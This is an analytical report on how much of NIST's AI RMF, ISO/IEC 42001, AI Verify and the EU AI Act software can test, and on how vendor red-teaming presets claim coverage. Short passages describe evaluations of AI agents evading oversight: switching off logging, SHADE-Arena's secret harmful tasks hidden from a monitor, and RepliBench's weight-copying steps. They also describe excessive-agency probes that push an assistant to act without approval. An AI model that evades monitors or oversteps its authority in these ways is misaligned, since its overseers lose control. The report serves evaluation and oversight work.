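Manage 2.4 is among the most testable subcategories, and it also shows how generous the counting rule is. It covers mechanisms for switching off a system that behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use. Software can test the switch, as it can the stop function in Article 14 of the AI Act. But people also have to understand who is responsible for using the switch, and the person on call may think that only the chief executive is allowed to use it.

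### All 72 subcategories

A dagger marks a debatable case.

| Function and outcome | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Govern, by proxy | 1.6† inventory of AI systems; 6.2† contingency plans for third-party failures |
| Govern, record check only | 1.1 legal requirements; 1.2 trustworthy AI in policy; 1.3 level of risk management; 1.4 risk process; 1.5 periodic review; 1.7 decommissioning; 2.1 roles; 2.2 training; 3.2 roles in overseeing AI; 4.1† safety-first mindset; 4.2 documenting and communicating risks; 4.3 testing and incident practices; 5.1 outside feedback; 5.2 use of that feedback; 6.1 third-party risks |
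| Govern, no test | 2.3 executive responsibility; 3.1 diverse team |
| Map, by proxy | 4.1† technology and legal risks of components |
| Map, record check only | 1.1 intended purpose and setting; 1.2 interdisciplinary participation; 1.3 mission and goals; 1.4 business value; 1.5 risk tolerance; 2.1 tasks and methods; 2.2 knowledge limits; 2.3 scientific integrity; 3.1 benefits; 3.2 costs; 3.3 scope; 3.4 operator proficiency; 3.5 oversight processes; 4.2 controls on components; 5.1 likelihood and size of impacts; 5.2 engagement with people involved |
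| Map, no test | 1.6 shared understanding of system requirements |
| Measure, tested | 2.4 monitoring in use; 2.5 validity and reliability; 2.6 safety |
| Measure, by proxy | 2.2† evaluations with human subjects; 2.3 performance in realistic conditions; 2.7 security and resilience; 2.9 explanation of the model; 2.10 privacy; 2.11 fairness and bias; 2.12 environmental impact; 3.3† complaints and appeals |
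| Measure, record check only | 1.1 choice of metrics and list of unmeasured risks; 2.1 test sets and tools; 2.8 transparency and accountability risks; 2.13† effectiveness of the metrics; 3.1 tracking of risks; 4.1 link to deployment context; 4.2 expert input on results; 4.3 improvements and declines |
| Measure, no test | 1.2† review of metrics and controls; 1.3† independent assessors; 3.2 tracking of hard-to-measure risks |
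| Manage, tested | 2.4 switching a system off; 3.2 monitoring of pre-trained models |
| Manage, by proxy | 2.2† sustaining the system's value; 3.1† monitoring of third parties; 4.1† monitoring plans after deployment |
| Manage, record check only | 1.3 responses to high-priority risks; 1.4 remaining risks; 2.3 response to unknown risks; 4.2 continual improvement; 4.3 communication of incidents |
| Manage, no test | 1.1† decision to proceed; 1.2 priorities; 2.1 resources and non-AI alternatives |

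Eight of the daggers mark proxies that a stricter reader would reject. For Measure 3.3, for example, software can submit a dummy complaint and check whether a ticket appears, but this shows only that the form works. Two more daggers mark Measures 1.3 and 2.13, which a reader could count as having proxies. For Measure 2.13, a program could compare an automated grader's verdicts with those that people gave on the same answers. Depending on how a reader classifies these ten cases, between 11 and 21 of the 72 subcategories have a test or a proxy. The remaining daggers mark choices between "record check only" and "no test", so they do not change that range.

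### The 38 controls of ISO/IEC 42001

The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without changes, and its *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) contains the full text. Of the 38 controls in Annex A, 25 require the organisation to document something.

The same counting rule gives these results:

| Group | Tested | By proxy | Record check only | No test |
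|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies (3) | | | A.2.2 AI policy; A.2.4 policy review | A.2.3 fit with other policies |
| A.3 Internal organisation (2) | | A.3.3† reporting of concerns | A.3.2 roles | |
| A.4 Resources (5) | | A.4.2† resources in general; A.4.3† data; A.4.4† tools; A.4.5† computing | A.4.6 people | |
| A.5 Impact assessment (4) | | | A.5.2 process; A.5.3 documentation; A.5.4† individuals and groups; A.5.5 society | |
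| A.6 Life cycle (9) | A.6.2.8 event logs | A.6.2.5† deployment; A.6.2.6† operation and monitoring | A.6.1.2 objectives; A.6.1.3 processes; A.6.2.2 system requirements; A.6.2.3 design; A.6.2.4† verification and validation; A.6.2.7 technical documentation | |
| A.7 Data (5) | A.7.4 quality | | A.7.2 data management; A.7.3 acquisition; A.7.5 provenance; A.7.6 preparation | |
| A.8 Information for others (4) | | A.8.2 information for users; A.8.3† external reporting | A.8.4 incident communication; A.8.5 reporting obligations | |
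| A.9 Use (3) | | A.9.4 intended use | A.9.2 processes; A.9.3 objectives | |
| A.10 Third parties and customers (3) | | | A.10.2 allocation of responsibilities; A.10.3 suppliers | A.10.4 customer needs |
| All (38) | 2 | 10 | 24 | 2 |

That leaves 26 of the 38 controls, or 68%, without an automated test. Depending on how the debatable cases are settled, between 4 and 14 controls have a test or a proxy, so the result is less stable than the one for NIST. The count depends heavily on the four inventory controls in A.4, which software can check only in the way it checks the inventory in Govern 1.6.

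Even A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, is mainly about documentation. It requires the organisation to define and document its test measures and specify criteria for their use. The guidance in Annex B adds that the organisation should evaluate the system against those criteria. A company could run excellent attack tests every night and still breach the control if it had not documented what counts as a pass.

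### Responsibilities and concerns (A.3)

Under A.3.2, an organisation defines and allocates roles and responsibilities for AI. Annex B gives twelve examples of areas that may need them, including security, human oversight, supplier relationships and data quality. A program can check that each area has a name beside it. The guidance says roles and responsibilities should be defined in enough detail for people to do their jobs, and only those people can really judge whether they are.

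A.3.3 requires a process for reporting concerns about what the organisation does with AI. An engineer might use it to report that managers are ignoring evidence of bias. The guidance describes a confidential or anonymous channel with qualified staff who have the power to investigate, a route to management, and protection from reprisals.

Software can submit a dummy concern through the reporting channel and time the reply. This is a reasonable check on whether the channel works, but it provides very little evidence about reprisals, which happen after a real person has reported something a manager did not want to hear. The number of reports is also hard to interpret, because a year without any may mean that staff had no concerns or that they did not trust the channel.

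### Impact assessment (A.5)

The four controls in A.5 cover how a system may harm or benefit individuals, groups and society. The organisation sets up a process, assesses the potential impacts, documents the results and keeps them for a defined period. Annex B lists matters to consider, such as people's legal position, life opportunities, well-being and human rights. It also mentions the particular needs of groups such as children, older people and workers.

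For the recruitment assistant, the assessment might begin with applicants it wrongly rejects. Someone then has to think of less obvious cases, such as a parent with a five-year gap in their CV or a person whose foreign degree has an unfamiliar name. It is debatable whether A.5.4 belongs in this section, because an automated bias test can compare rankings for any group the company has labelled in its data, though not for unlabelled groups.

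A language model could probably help here by suggesting groups that the company left out of the assessment. It could also write the whole assessment in two minutes. That document might be better than one by a tired manager and pass every record check, even if nobody at the company had considered the impacts before deciding to sell the system. The main text of the standard partly addresses this by also requiring the organisation to consider the assessment's results in its risk assessment. An assessor could look for a decision that changed because of the assessment.

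### Data (A.7)

A.7.4 is one of the two controls that software can test directly. Under this control, the organisation defines data quality requirements and ensures that its data meet them. If the company decides that no more than 1% of CVs may lack a date, a program can count the undated ones, and the result depends on the actual data.

The other four controls in the group depend on records. For A.7.3, on acquiring data, Annex B suggests recording the data's sources, earlier uses, known biases, and rights such as copyright. Most of these facts come from whoever supplied the data.

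A.7.5, on provenance, is weaker than its title suggests. According to the guidance, an organisation should consider whether it needs measures to verify the recorded history of its data, so a company can decide against verification for a stated reason and still follow the guidance.

### Suppliers and customers (A.10)

Few companies build an AI system alone. The recruitment company might license its language model from one firm, buy old CVs from another and sell the finished assistant to a hundred employers. Under A.10.2, the company ensures that responsibilities are divided among all of them, itself included. Without that division, if the assistant leaks an applicant's address, each firm may assume that another will tell the applicant and fix the fault.

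Software can find the contracts, and a language model can list who promised what and point out a duty that no contract mentions. Such gaps are easy to miss across several long agreements. Neither program can predict whether the supplier will respond when contacted.

A.10.3 is meant to ensure that what suppliers provide fits the organisation's own approach to responsible AI. Under the guidance, an organisation should require corrective action when a supplier's component does not perform as intended. A program can detect such a problem by rerunning its tests each time the model supplier releases a new version. But a small customer of a very large model supplier may have no way to make the supplier correct it.

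Under A.10.4, the organisation takes its customers' needs and expectations into account, which gives software little to examine. A satisfaction score would be some evidence, but customers can be happy with a system that treats applicants badly.

### The clauses outside Annex A

A tool that covered all 38 controls in Annex A would still leave out much of the standard. Gierl (2026) points out in *ISO 42001* that the main clauses, 4 to 10, are mandatory, unlike those controls.

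An organisation has to determine its role in relation to each AI system, for example as a developer, provider or user, a duty Gierl singles out as unusual among ISO standards. The role affects which controls apply. A company that fine-tunes a licensed model may see itself as only a user, and software that relies on that classification will then check the company against the wrong controls.

Other clauses concern what people do. Top management has to demonstrate leadership and commitment. Designated managers have to approve the plan for treating risks and accept the risks that remain. Everyone who works under the organisation's control has to be aware of the AI policy and of what happens if they do not conform. A program can show that every employee opened the policy, but an auditor will learn more about their awareness by asking a few of them what it says.

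A test result for one framework does not count as evidence for the other just because a crosswalk links them. NIST's crosswalk matches Measure 2.7, on security and resilience, with seven ISO items. These include roles and responsibilities, fit with other policies, and the process for assessing impacts, but not verification and validation, so the match shows only that the topics are related.

### How Singapore's AI Verify divides the work

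AI Verify, a framework developed by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates technical tests from other evidence. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* sets out 11 principles. For each one, a company describes the outcomes it wants, carries out certain processes and provides evidence. These process checks mostly depend on documents. In one example from the transparency section, a company designs a policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy itself.

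According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Toolkit*, the toolkit for traditional AI models has technical tests for only three of the 11 principles: fairness, explainability and robustness. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* describes AI Verify as validating systems against the principles "through standardised tests", which is accurate for all 11 only if "tests" includes the process checks.

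The number has stayed at three since the launch in 2022, when Out-Law News reported that three of AI Verify's eight principles could be assessed by both technical tests and process checks. Its account of interpretability shows why a company might need both. The technical test identifies which factors influence a model's output. The process check looks for documents on why the company chose that model, including the risks and trade-offs it considered. A test could show that the recruitment assistant gives great weight to an applicant's university, but not why the company considered this acceptable.

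The current framework has 106 process checks, up from 85 in the toolkit's older documentation, the AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*. Only 17 belong to the three principles with technical tests. The other 89 belong to the remaining eight principles, including 14 for accountability, 9 for human agency and oversight, and 4 for data governance.

A summary by the AI Verify Foundation (2024) lists additional tools for applications built on language models, including safety and capability benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and automated red teaming. In May 2025, the foundation extended the framework itself to generative AI. If the benchmarks and attacks count as tests of safety and security, they raise the number of principles with a technical test from three to five, but they do not add a test for accountability or data governance.

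Comparing AI Verify with the other two frameworks shows the same pattern. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description* (2024) matches NIST's Govern 1 with process checks, such as following Singapore's data protection guidance and verifying data quality. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) also matches the nine groups in ISO/IEC 42001's Annex A with process checks. Only the groups on the system life cycle (A.6) and data (A.7) correspond to any principle that has a technical test in the traditional toolkit. Internal organisation (A.3) and third-party relationships (A.10) correspond mainly to accountability, for which a company's evidence is documents.

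## What the EU AI Act asks that no test covers

The AI Act sets out its duties for high-risk systems in legal prose, not in numbered subcategories like NIST's 72. One sentence can contain several duties, so any count depends on how someone divides the text. Buscemi and colleagues divide it into 11 groups and 48 smaller requirements, and list 66 activities for verifying them.

Each activity is labelled as a test or a control. A test measures how the system behaves. A control checks an organisation's processes, documents and safeguards, so "process check" is a clearer name. Only 13 of the 66 activities (20%) are tests, and they serve 10 of the 48 smaller requirements.

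| Group of duties | Activities | Tests | Example of a process check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 7 | 0 | Operators can supervise the system and step in |
| Technical robustness and safety | 7 | 5 | A person takes over if the system fails |
| Privacy and data governance | 9 | 1 | The organisation collects only the data it needs |
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | The system's makers explain technical terms in plain language |
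| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 5 | 2 | Affected people take part in design and testing |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 3 | 1 | The design respects fundamental rights |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 | Each stage of the life cycle has defined roles |
| Quality management | 4 | 0 | The organisation audits itself and corrects failures |
| Risk management | 9 | 1 | The provider decides whether the system is high-risk |
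| Technical documentation | 5 | 1 | The provider documents the intended purpose |
| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 | The organisation has rules for keeping and deleting records |
| All | 66 | 13 | |

The total of 66 reflects one team's reading and covers somewhat more than the law requires. Seven of the groups come from ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019, and some activities come from other documents. For example, the Act does not require verifying that the organisation has appointed an independent ethics committee or officer. Buscemi and colleagues take that activity from a UNESCO recommendation.

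### Tests that only ask whether somebody tested

Five of the 13 tests check only that testing took place. The activity for red teaming, for example, is to examine whether anyone conducts adversarial testing to find vulnerabilities. The recruitment company could satisfy that wording even if its adversarial tests showed the assistant leaking applicants' addresses. The activities for stress testing, deliberate fault injection, gaps in the data and fairness metrics have the same weakness. An assessor would probably also ask for the results, but the list, read literally, does not require them to be good.

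The marking is also wrong in the other direction, because software could directly test at least eight of the process checks. It could send the stop command, look for the notice that users are dealing with an AI, and try to log in as a recruiter who should have no access. It could turn off an optional AI feature to see whether it stays off, disable a component to see whether the backup takes over, or force an error to see whether the case reaches a person's queue. It could also search the training data for names that the company should have replaced with codes, and trigger an event to see whether the log records it.

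Between 8 and 21 of the 66 activities (12% to 32%) are automated tests, depending on how a reader classifies these cases. Neither count includes any of the four quality management activities, which are a policy from top management, document control, internal audits and continual improvement. For accountability, automated tests are at best proxies, such as a dummy complaint.

Buscemi and colleagues apply their list to a system at Scania, the Swedish truck maker, that detects cyberattacks inside connected vehicles. For red teaming, they report that the system faced synthetic attacks. For organisational oversight, they instead give an instruction to define who is responsible for authorising deployment. Elsewhere they report that the roles for data handling, model design and validation are clearly documented, but this is only a check of records.

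Counting the missing tests understates how much the ones for human oversight matter, because the overseer is there partly to catch what the robustness tests miss. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that oversight under Article 14 should prevent or minimise risks, in particular those that persist after the provider has met the other requirements. Until the European standard on oversight is finished, providers have to rely on interim guidance such as the recommendations of AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency.

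### COMPL-AI and the principles without a benchmark

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to turn the whole Act into tests for language models. It derived 18 technical requirements from the ethical principles in the Act's preamble and found benchmarks for 12 of them. The 12 models it tested, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, but its decisions about what to leave out are still useful to know because later tools have inherited them.

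Guldimann and colleagues found no technical requirement in the principle of human agency and oversight, which in their view concerns society and whole systems and imposes nothing on the underlying model. That is reasonable for a project that tests models in isolation, since the same model can have an attentive overseer at one company and none at another. But Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, so a company that tests one with COMPL-AI must still meet the whole oversight duty. Guldimann and colleagues also set accountability aside because the preamble names it as a principle without defining it.

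COMPL-AI has no tool for two of its 18 requirements, corrigibility and explainability. It defines corrigibility as how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. In Article 7, this is a factor in deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list, so it is arguably not a duty on providers. Explainability is a clearer gap. A language model can write an explanation of its answer, but the explanation may not reflect how the model reached that answer. For two more requirements, a general description and environmental impact, the provider fills in a form. Two others, summaries of risks and evaluations, reuse the results from other requirements.

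GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84 out of 1. The score is an average over five principles and excludes human oversight, which nobody assessed. Counting oversight as a zero would have lowered the score to 0.70. That would be unfair to the model, but leaving oversight out makes it easy to forget that it wasn't assessed.

The averages also leave out benchmarks that the researchers could not run. GPT-4 Turbo's transparency score of 0.71 covers four requirements, while Claude 3 Opus's score of 0.64 covers three because the model has no result for interpretability. The two scores therefore measure slightly different things.

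The problem is clearest in privacy and data governance, where all 12 models scored 0.99 or 1.00. Guldimann and colleagues had no access to the models' training data, so they left its suitability out of the score. Their privacy benchmark detected no memorised personal data in any model, so every model got full marks on it. Their copyright benchmark checked only for passages from certain popular books. They say that near-perfect scores like these make the benchmarks largely ineffective, but someone who saw only the score might conclude that the developers handled their data well.

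Guldimann and colleagues report that none of the popular models in their study met even the Act's non-technical requirements, mainly because developers disclosed too little about training and data. No benchmark measured this failure, which was the most serious in the study.

As of March 2026, the code page for *COMPL-AI*, a project by ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, listed 27 benchmarks under nine requirements. Nine of the benchmarks measured capabilities such as mathematics and coding. Human oversight came first in the page's list of principles but had no requirement or benchmark. Privacy, copyright and watermarking had none either, though this may be temporary, because the team was rebuilding the suite and planned to add the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice.

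### A bank's dashboard built on the same list

BNP Paribas, a French bank, uses the 18 requirements in a dashboard for staff who approve AI systems but do not write code. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank handles the six requirements that have no benchmark. Named human reviewers assess explainability and corrigibility, and staff complete forms for three others. The dashboard labels all five as attestations so that nobody mistakes them for measurements.

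For the sixth, environmental impact, the software measures the electricity that each evaluation uses. A run on Llama 3.1 8B took 85 minutes and used 0.0169 kilowatt-hours. The measurement is accurate, but the Act's documentation duty for general-purpose models covers the energy consumption of the model itself, including its training. A bank that downloads a finished model usually cannot observe that consumption. Quériaux and colleagues therefore treat the measurement as partial evidence.

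In a trial with four models, the scores for two of the benchmarked requirements did not test the models and could not have changed if a model got worse. Privacy was 0.728 for every model because the software scanned 230 invented banking documents without querying the model. Robustness was 1.000 for every model because a simpler check replaced the real one. Together, the two scores contributed 34.6 points to each model's headline score, which ranged from 58.9 to 67.0 out of 100. The paper discloses both problems, and the dashboard marks the substitute robustness check.

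Quériaux and colleagues also asked ten people factual questions about a set of results. Participants answered 42 of 60 questions correctly with the dashboard and 27 of 60 with the raw files. The dashboard did worse on one type of question, counting the benchmarks that had run. Three of ten answers were correct with the dashboard, against seven of ten with the files. This difference is small enough to be chance, and nine of the ten participants were AI researchers, not compliance staff. A real effect is plausible, though, because the dashboard groups benchmarks under requirements while the log lists them one per line.

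### Governance-as-Code and its 43 checks

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) extends testing from the model to the system around it. It turns Articles 8 to 15 into 43 checks that run automatically before each release, at release and while the system is in use. Each check passes or fails and saves a record linked to the relevant article.

| Module | Checks | Main articles |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness testing | 9 | 15 |
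| Risk registry | 8 | 9 |
| Data lineage | 7 | 10, 11 and 53 |
| Oversight | 7 | 14 |
| Audit logging | 7 | 12 |
| Output monitoring | 5 | 10 and 13 |

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, so their behaviour can change when the company updates the documents, even though the model stays the same. One of the risk checks detects these updates, which a yearly audit would miss. The software computes a checksum of the document collection and compares it with the one from the last risk assessment. If they differ, the check fails until somebody reassesses the system.

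Paul and Nandy also deal openly with vague legal terms. Article 15 asks for an "appropriate" level of robustness, and they calculate a pass mark for it:

pass mark = max(floor, claimed level − permitted drop)

The floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. The claimed level comes from the provider's own technical documentation. If the recruitment company claims that its assistant resists 95% of attacks, permits a drop of four points and uses a floor of 90%, the assistant has to resist 91% to pass. A lower claim makes the test easier, but the pass mark never falls below the floor, so a claim of 92% would give a pass mark of 90%. The software records all three numbers and their sources, so an assessor can dispute them.

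To test for bias, the software sends the same question many times, changing only a detail such as the user's apparent age. It then compares eight features of the answers, including how cautious and how hard to read they are. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that this will miss any bias the eight features do not capture.

The software's checks were tried on two company systems. The first was a high-risk advisory chatbot that answered 12,000 queries a day. Lawyers and engineers had audited it by hand against Articles 8 to 15 and found eight problems, and the software found the same eight. One was that the company had rebuilt the document collection three times in six weeks without a new risk assessment, while the rate of invented answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. Others were that people reviewed few of the answers and that the records of where the training data came from had gaps. The second system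 wrote marketing copy, and the software matched all four findings of its manual audit.

The manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours and the automated one took 18. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures the software had flagged, which required human judgment. The checks add about 45 minutes to each release, so most of the saving comes from collecting evidence faster.

These are good results from a very small sample. If the 12 matches were independent, the 95% lower limit on the true match rate would be 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%. But the matches come from only two systems, so the real uncertainty is larger. The manual audit is also the answer key, so the comparison cannot reveal a problem that both methods missed. Paul and Nandy do not say whether they wrote the checks before they knew the auditors' findings, and it is easier to write checks that catch the eight problems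 if you already know what they are.

Several of the matches also involve work that was never done. The company edited the chatbot's instructions three times, and no compliance review followed. Software is good at detecting that a review never happened, but the same check would probably have passed a review done only as a formality.

The paper reports its coverage of Articles 8 to 15 as 43 out of 43. The total is the number of checks Paul and Nandy wrote, so the figure would be 100% no matter how much of the law they left out.

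### The legal judgments behind the checks

Governance-as-Code leaves out quality management (Article 17), the conformity assessment procedure (Article 43) and registration (Article 49). Paul and Nandy describe these as process requirements that a software pipeline does not cover. They also assume the company has already classified its system correctly under Article 6, because classification is a legal judgment.

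If the recruitment company wrongly decides that its assistant is not high-risk, it may never run the 43 checks. Buscemi and colleagues include this classification among their 66 activities, as a process check. A language model could suggest a classification from a description of the system, but the answer depends on what the company intends the system to do and how honestly it describes that purpose.

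The EU's July 2026 changes to the Act have added to these judgments. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), AI in a regulated product now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count, unless its failure would endanger people. Someone has to decide which description fits a feature that stops a machine early to save electricity and also happens to protect the operator's hand.

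The new timetable makes it more important to judge whether a change to a system is "substantial" in law. A system listed in Annex III that is on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the high-risk requirements only if the provider substantially modifies it afterwards, although Orrick notes a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. If the recruitment company starts selling its assistant in mid-2027 and replaces the document collection a year later, a checksum will show that the collection changed, but not whether the change is substantial, which determines whether most of the duties in this section apply to the company.

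Testing for bias can itself create a duty that no automated test covers. The July changes let more companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias, but only where strictly necessary and after considering whether synthetic or less sensitive data would be enough. Software can run the bias test and delete the data on time, but someone has to ask the people who made the choice whether they seriously considered the alternatives.

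### What 194,955 benchmark questions test

Providers of general-purpose models have different duties. For models with systemic risk, a central duty is evaluation. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists traits that could contribute to large-scale harm. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how far well-known benchmarks test for these traits, using 22 categories: 13 capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and 9 propensities, such as a tendency to discriminate.

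They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, supplied 115,700 of them, and BBQ, a test of social bias, supplied 58,492. The others were CommonsenseQA, BIG-Bench Hard, Humanity's Last Exam and TruthfulQA. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each question with the categories it tested.

| Category | Questions | Share of all questions | Average share per benchmark |
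|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 53.7% | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% | 17.2% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 18.6% | 31.2% |
| Processing images, sound and other media | 9,502 | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | 1,857 | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| Cyberattack skills | 31 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 | 0.01% | 0.004% |
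| Autonomy | 5 | 0.003% | 0.002% |

The shares overlap because one question can belong to several categories. The last column gives each benchmark equal weight, so MMLU does not dominate. Five categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination with them.

Even where a topic has many benchmark questions, they test less of it than the count suggests. Most of the hallucination questions are MMLU exam questions, where any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. Most of the questions on images and other media are text that describes something visual, such as a geometry diagram. The 813 questions on whether a model shares human values mostly test knowledge of ethical theories, which a badly behaved model could also have. BBQ supplies 96% of the questions on bias and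 covers nine characteristics from a mainly Western point of view.

The labels seem fairly accurate overall. On 597 questions that experts had also labelled, the model's agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the 12.4% in the table is probably an error. The model labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of harmful behaviour, and gave the hallucination label to the same number, although the exam consists of difficult academic questions. The experts had labelled only 30 questions from it.

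A zero in this study means that none of the six benchmarks has a question testing for the trait, though software may still be able to test for it. To test for evading oversight, for example, an evaluator can give an AI agent a task on a computer that keeps logs and check whether the agent turns off the logging. Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks that AI companies commonly report, added Humanity's Last Exam, and left out specialised evaluations by organisations such as METR and Apollo Research.

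Tests of this kind already existed when the study came out in August 2025. RepliBench, from the UK AI Security Institute, breaks self-replication into steps such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's weights. METR's RE-Bench gives AI agents research engineering problems and compares their results with those of human experts. SHADE-Arena gives an agent an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and tests whether it can finish both without a monitor noticing.

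Software for running such evaluations is also easier to get. The same institute, known as UK AISI, has a public catalogue of tests for its testing framework, Inspect, which COMPL-AI now uses. In some of these tests, an agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where mistakes do no harm. Evaluators can observe what a model does over many steps, which they cannot do with a multiple-choice exam.

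The code also calls for outside evaluators. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), these evaluators should have adequate access, for example to the model's internal activity, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures. A provider can go without them if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. Software could count the emails that the provider sent to evaluators, but people would still have to decide whether the effort was reasonable.

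So the gap that Prandi and colleagues measured is closing, at least for several of the capabilities. Even if it closed completely, the provider would still have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and who may make that decision.

### Responsibility and risk culture in the code of practice

Much of the code concerns the provider's own staff and managers. Measure 8.1 sets out four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk, and the two measures after it are even harder to test.

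Under Measure 8.2, the provider gives the people with those responsibilities enough resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. Software can count a safety team's members and the computing hours they used, but it can't determine whether eight people are enough for a model with a hundred million users. A well-funded team can also lack information, for example if it learns about a new model only a week before release.

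The copyright chapter also mixes duties that outsiders can test with duties they can't. A signatory has to define internal responsibilities in its copyright policy and obey websites' machine-readable instructions to crawlers, the programs that collect text for training. It also needs a contact point for complaints, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Anyone can set up a website that forbids crawlers and check whether the company's crawler collects the pages anyway, or email the contact point to see whether somebody replies. Neither check shows whether the company handles complaints fairly, or whether the person responsible for copyright can stop engineers from using a dataset.

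Measure 8.3 is about promoting a healthy risk culture. The code gives examples of what this could look like:

- leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff;
- staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk;
- people who assess risks have enough independence, and their incentives do not encourage excessive risk-taking;
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns;
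- staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports appropriately;
- the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against those who report risks to the authorities.

The yearly notice is the easiest to check, since a program can confirm that every worker received it. The survey and the reporting channels provide only indirect evidence. For example, closing a report within an hour doesn't show that it was reviewed, because a manager can reject it without reading it.

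A language model could test part of the example about leaders by reading transcripts of company meetings and counting how often the chief executive mentions the safety framework. But employees also notice what happens afterwards, such as whether the engineer who delayed a launch over a safety concern gets the next promotion.

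## How to read a tool's claim to cover a framework

Companies that sell testing tools often advertise that their tools cover a framework. Confident AI, for example, offers dashboards "so you can prove compliance" and supports the NIST framework among others. DeepTeam's *The LLM Red Teaming Framework*, the page for the open-source tool behind those dashboards, describes the tool as automatically matching framework categories to attacks.

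The frameworks do not specify which attacks correspond to which requirements. Bhaladhare's master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (2026), notes that the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 lack testable controls, so each vendor decides this for itself. To check a claim of coverage, a reader needs to know what the vendor counted, out of what total, and whether a breach of the requirement would change the results.

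Promptfoo is a good example because it publishes its mappings in full. It may also reach more users soon, since OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring Promptfoo and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents that do office work. A company that then used Promptfoo to test an OpenAI model would be relying on a test from the model's own maker.

### What Promptfoo's NIST preset lists

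Promptfoo states that its red teaming focuses mainly on the Measure function. Its NIST preset, a ready-made selection of plugins, has nothing for Govern, Map or Manage, which together hold 50 of the 72 subcategories. The preset lists 21 of the 22 Measure subcategories, omitting Measure 1.3, on independent assessors. One of the 21, Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, has no plugins, so 20 subcategories have at least one.

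Promptfoo's list uses NIST's numbers, but eight of its 21 descriptions describe a different requirement from the one NIST gives that number. Promptfoo describes Measure 2.8 as evaluating privacy and data protection practices, while NIST's Measure 2.8 covers transparency and accountability risks. Promptfoo describes Measure 2.4 as regular safety evaluation, which NIST puts under 2.6. NIST's 2.4 covers monitoring the system in use, so a customer who looks for evidence of monitoring under 2.4 in Promptfoo's results will find a safety score.

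Some of these look like copying errors. The descriptions of 3.3 and 4.1 are the same sentence about user feedback, and most of NIST's text for 4.3 appears under 4.2.

Other descriptions cover the right subject but leave out part of the requirement. NIST's Measure 3.3 calls for ways for people to report problems and appeal the system's outcomes, but Promptfoo mentions only the reports. Promptfoo's description of Measure 1.1 omits the duty to document risks that an organisation will not or cannot measure, so a company that worked only from this list might never learn of that duty.

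### Which probes are behind which label

Nineteen plugins supply the results for all 20 labels. One of them, "excessive agency", checks whether the system takes actions it has no authority to take. It is the only plugin for four labels and appears with a misinformation plugin for nine more.

The recruitment assistant might receive a prompt designed to make it send rejection emails without a recruiter's approval. If it refuses every time and spreads no misinformation, it does well under 13 labels, including explaining the model (2.9), handling complaints (3.3) and consulting experts about the results (4.2). It does well under these labels even if the company has no complaints process and no experts.

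Measure 2.1 is about documenting test sets and tools, but the preset tests it with the same five personal-data plugins it runs for privacy. A company that kept no record of its tests would pass as long as its assistant leaked no personal data. Promptfoo separately advises users to document their testing, but following that advice doesn't affect the score.

Promptfoo's NIST preset tests fairness (2.11) with plugins that try to provoke harassment, hate speech and insults. These can miss an assistant that ranks women below equally qualified men in polite language. Promptfoo also has plugins for bias by age, disability, gender and race. Its ISO preset includes them, and a user could easily add them to the NIST run.

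Sharing plugins between labels also distorts any score that counts labels. Suppose a label fails when any of its plugins finds a fault:

- An assistant whose only fault is overstepping its authority fails 13 of 20 labels, or 65%.
- An assistant that only leaks personal data fails 3 of 20, or 15%.
- An assistant that only passes on malicious database commands fails 1 of 20, or 5%, although an attacker could use that fault to delete every applicant's file.

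### Claimed and strict coverage of the NIST framework

The table compares each of the 22 subcategories with its description in the preset and indicates whether a breach of the actual requirement would change the result. "Often" means the probes are a reasonable proxy, and "weakly" means a stricter reader would reject them as a proxy.

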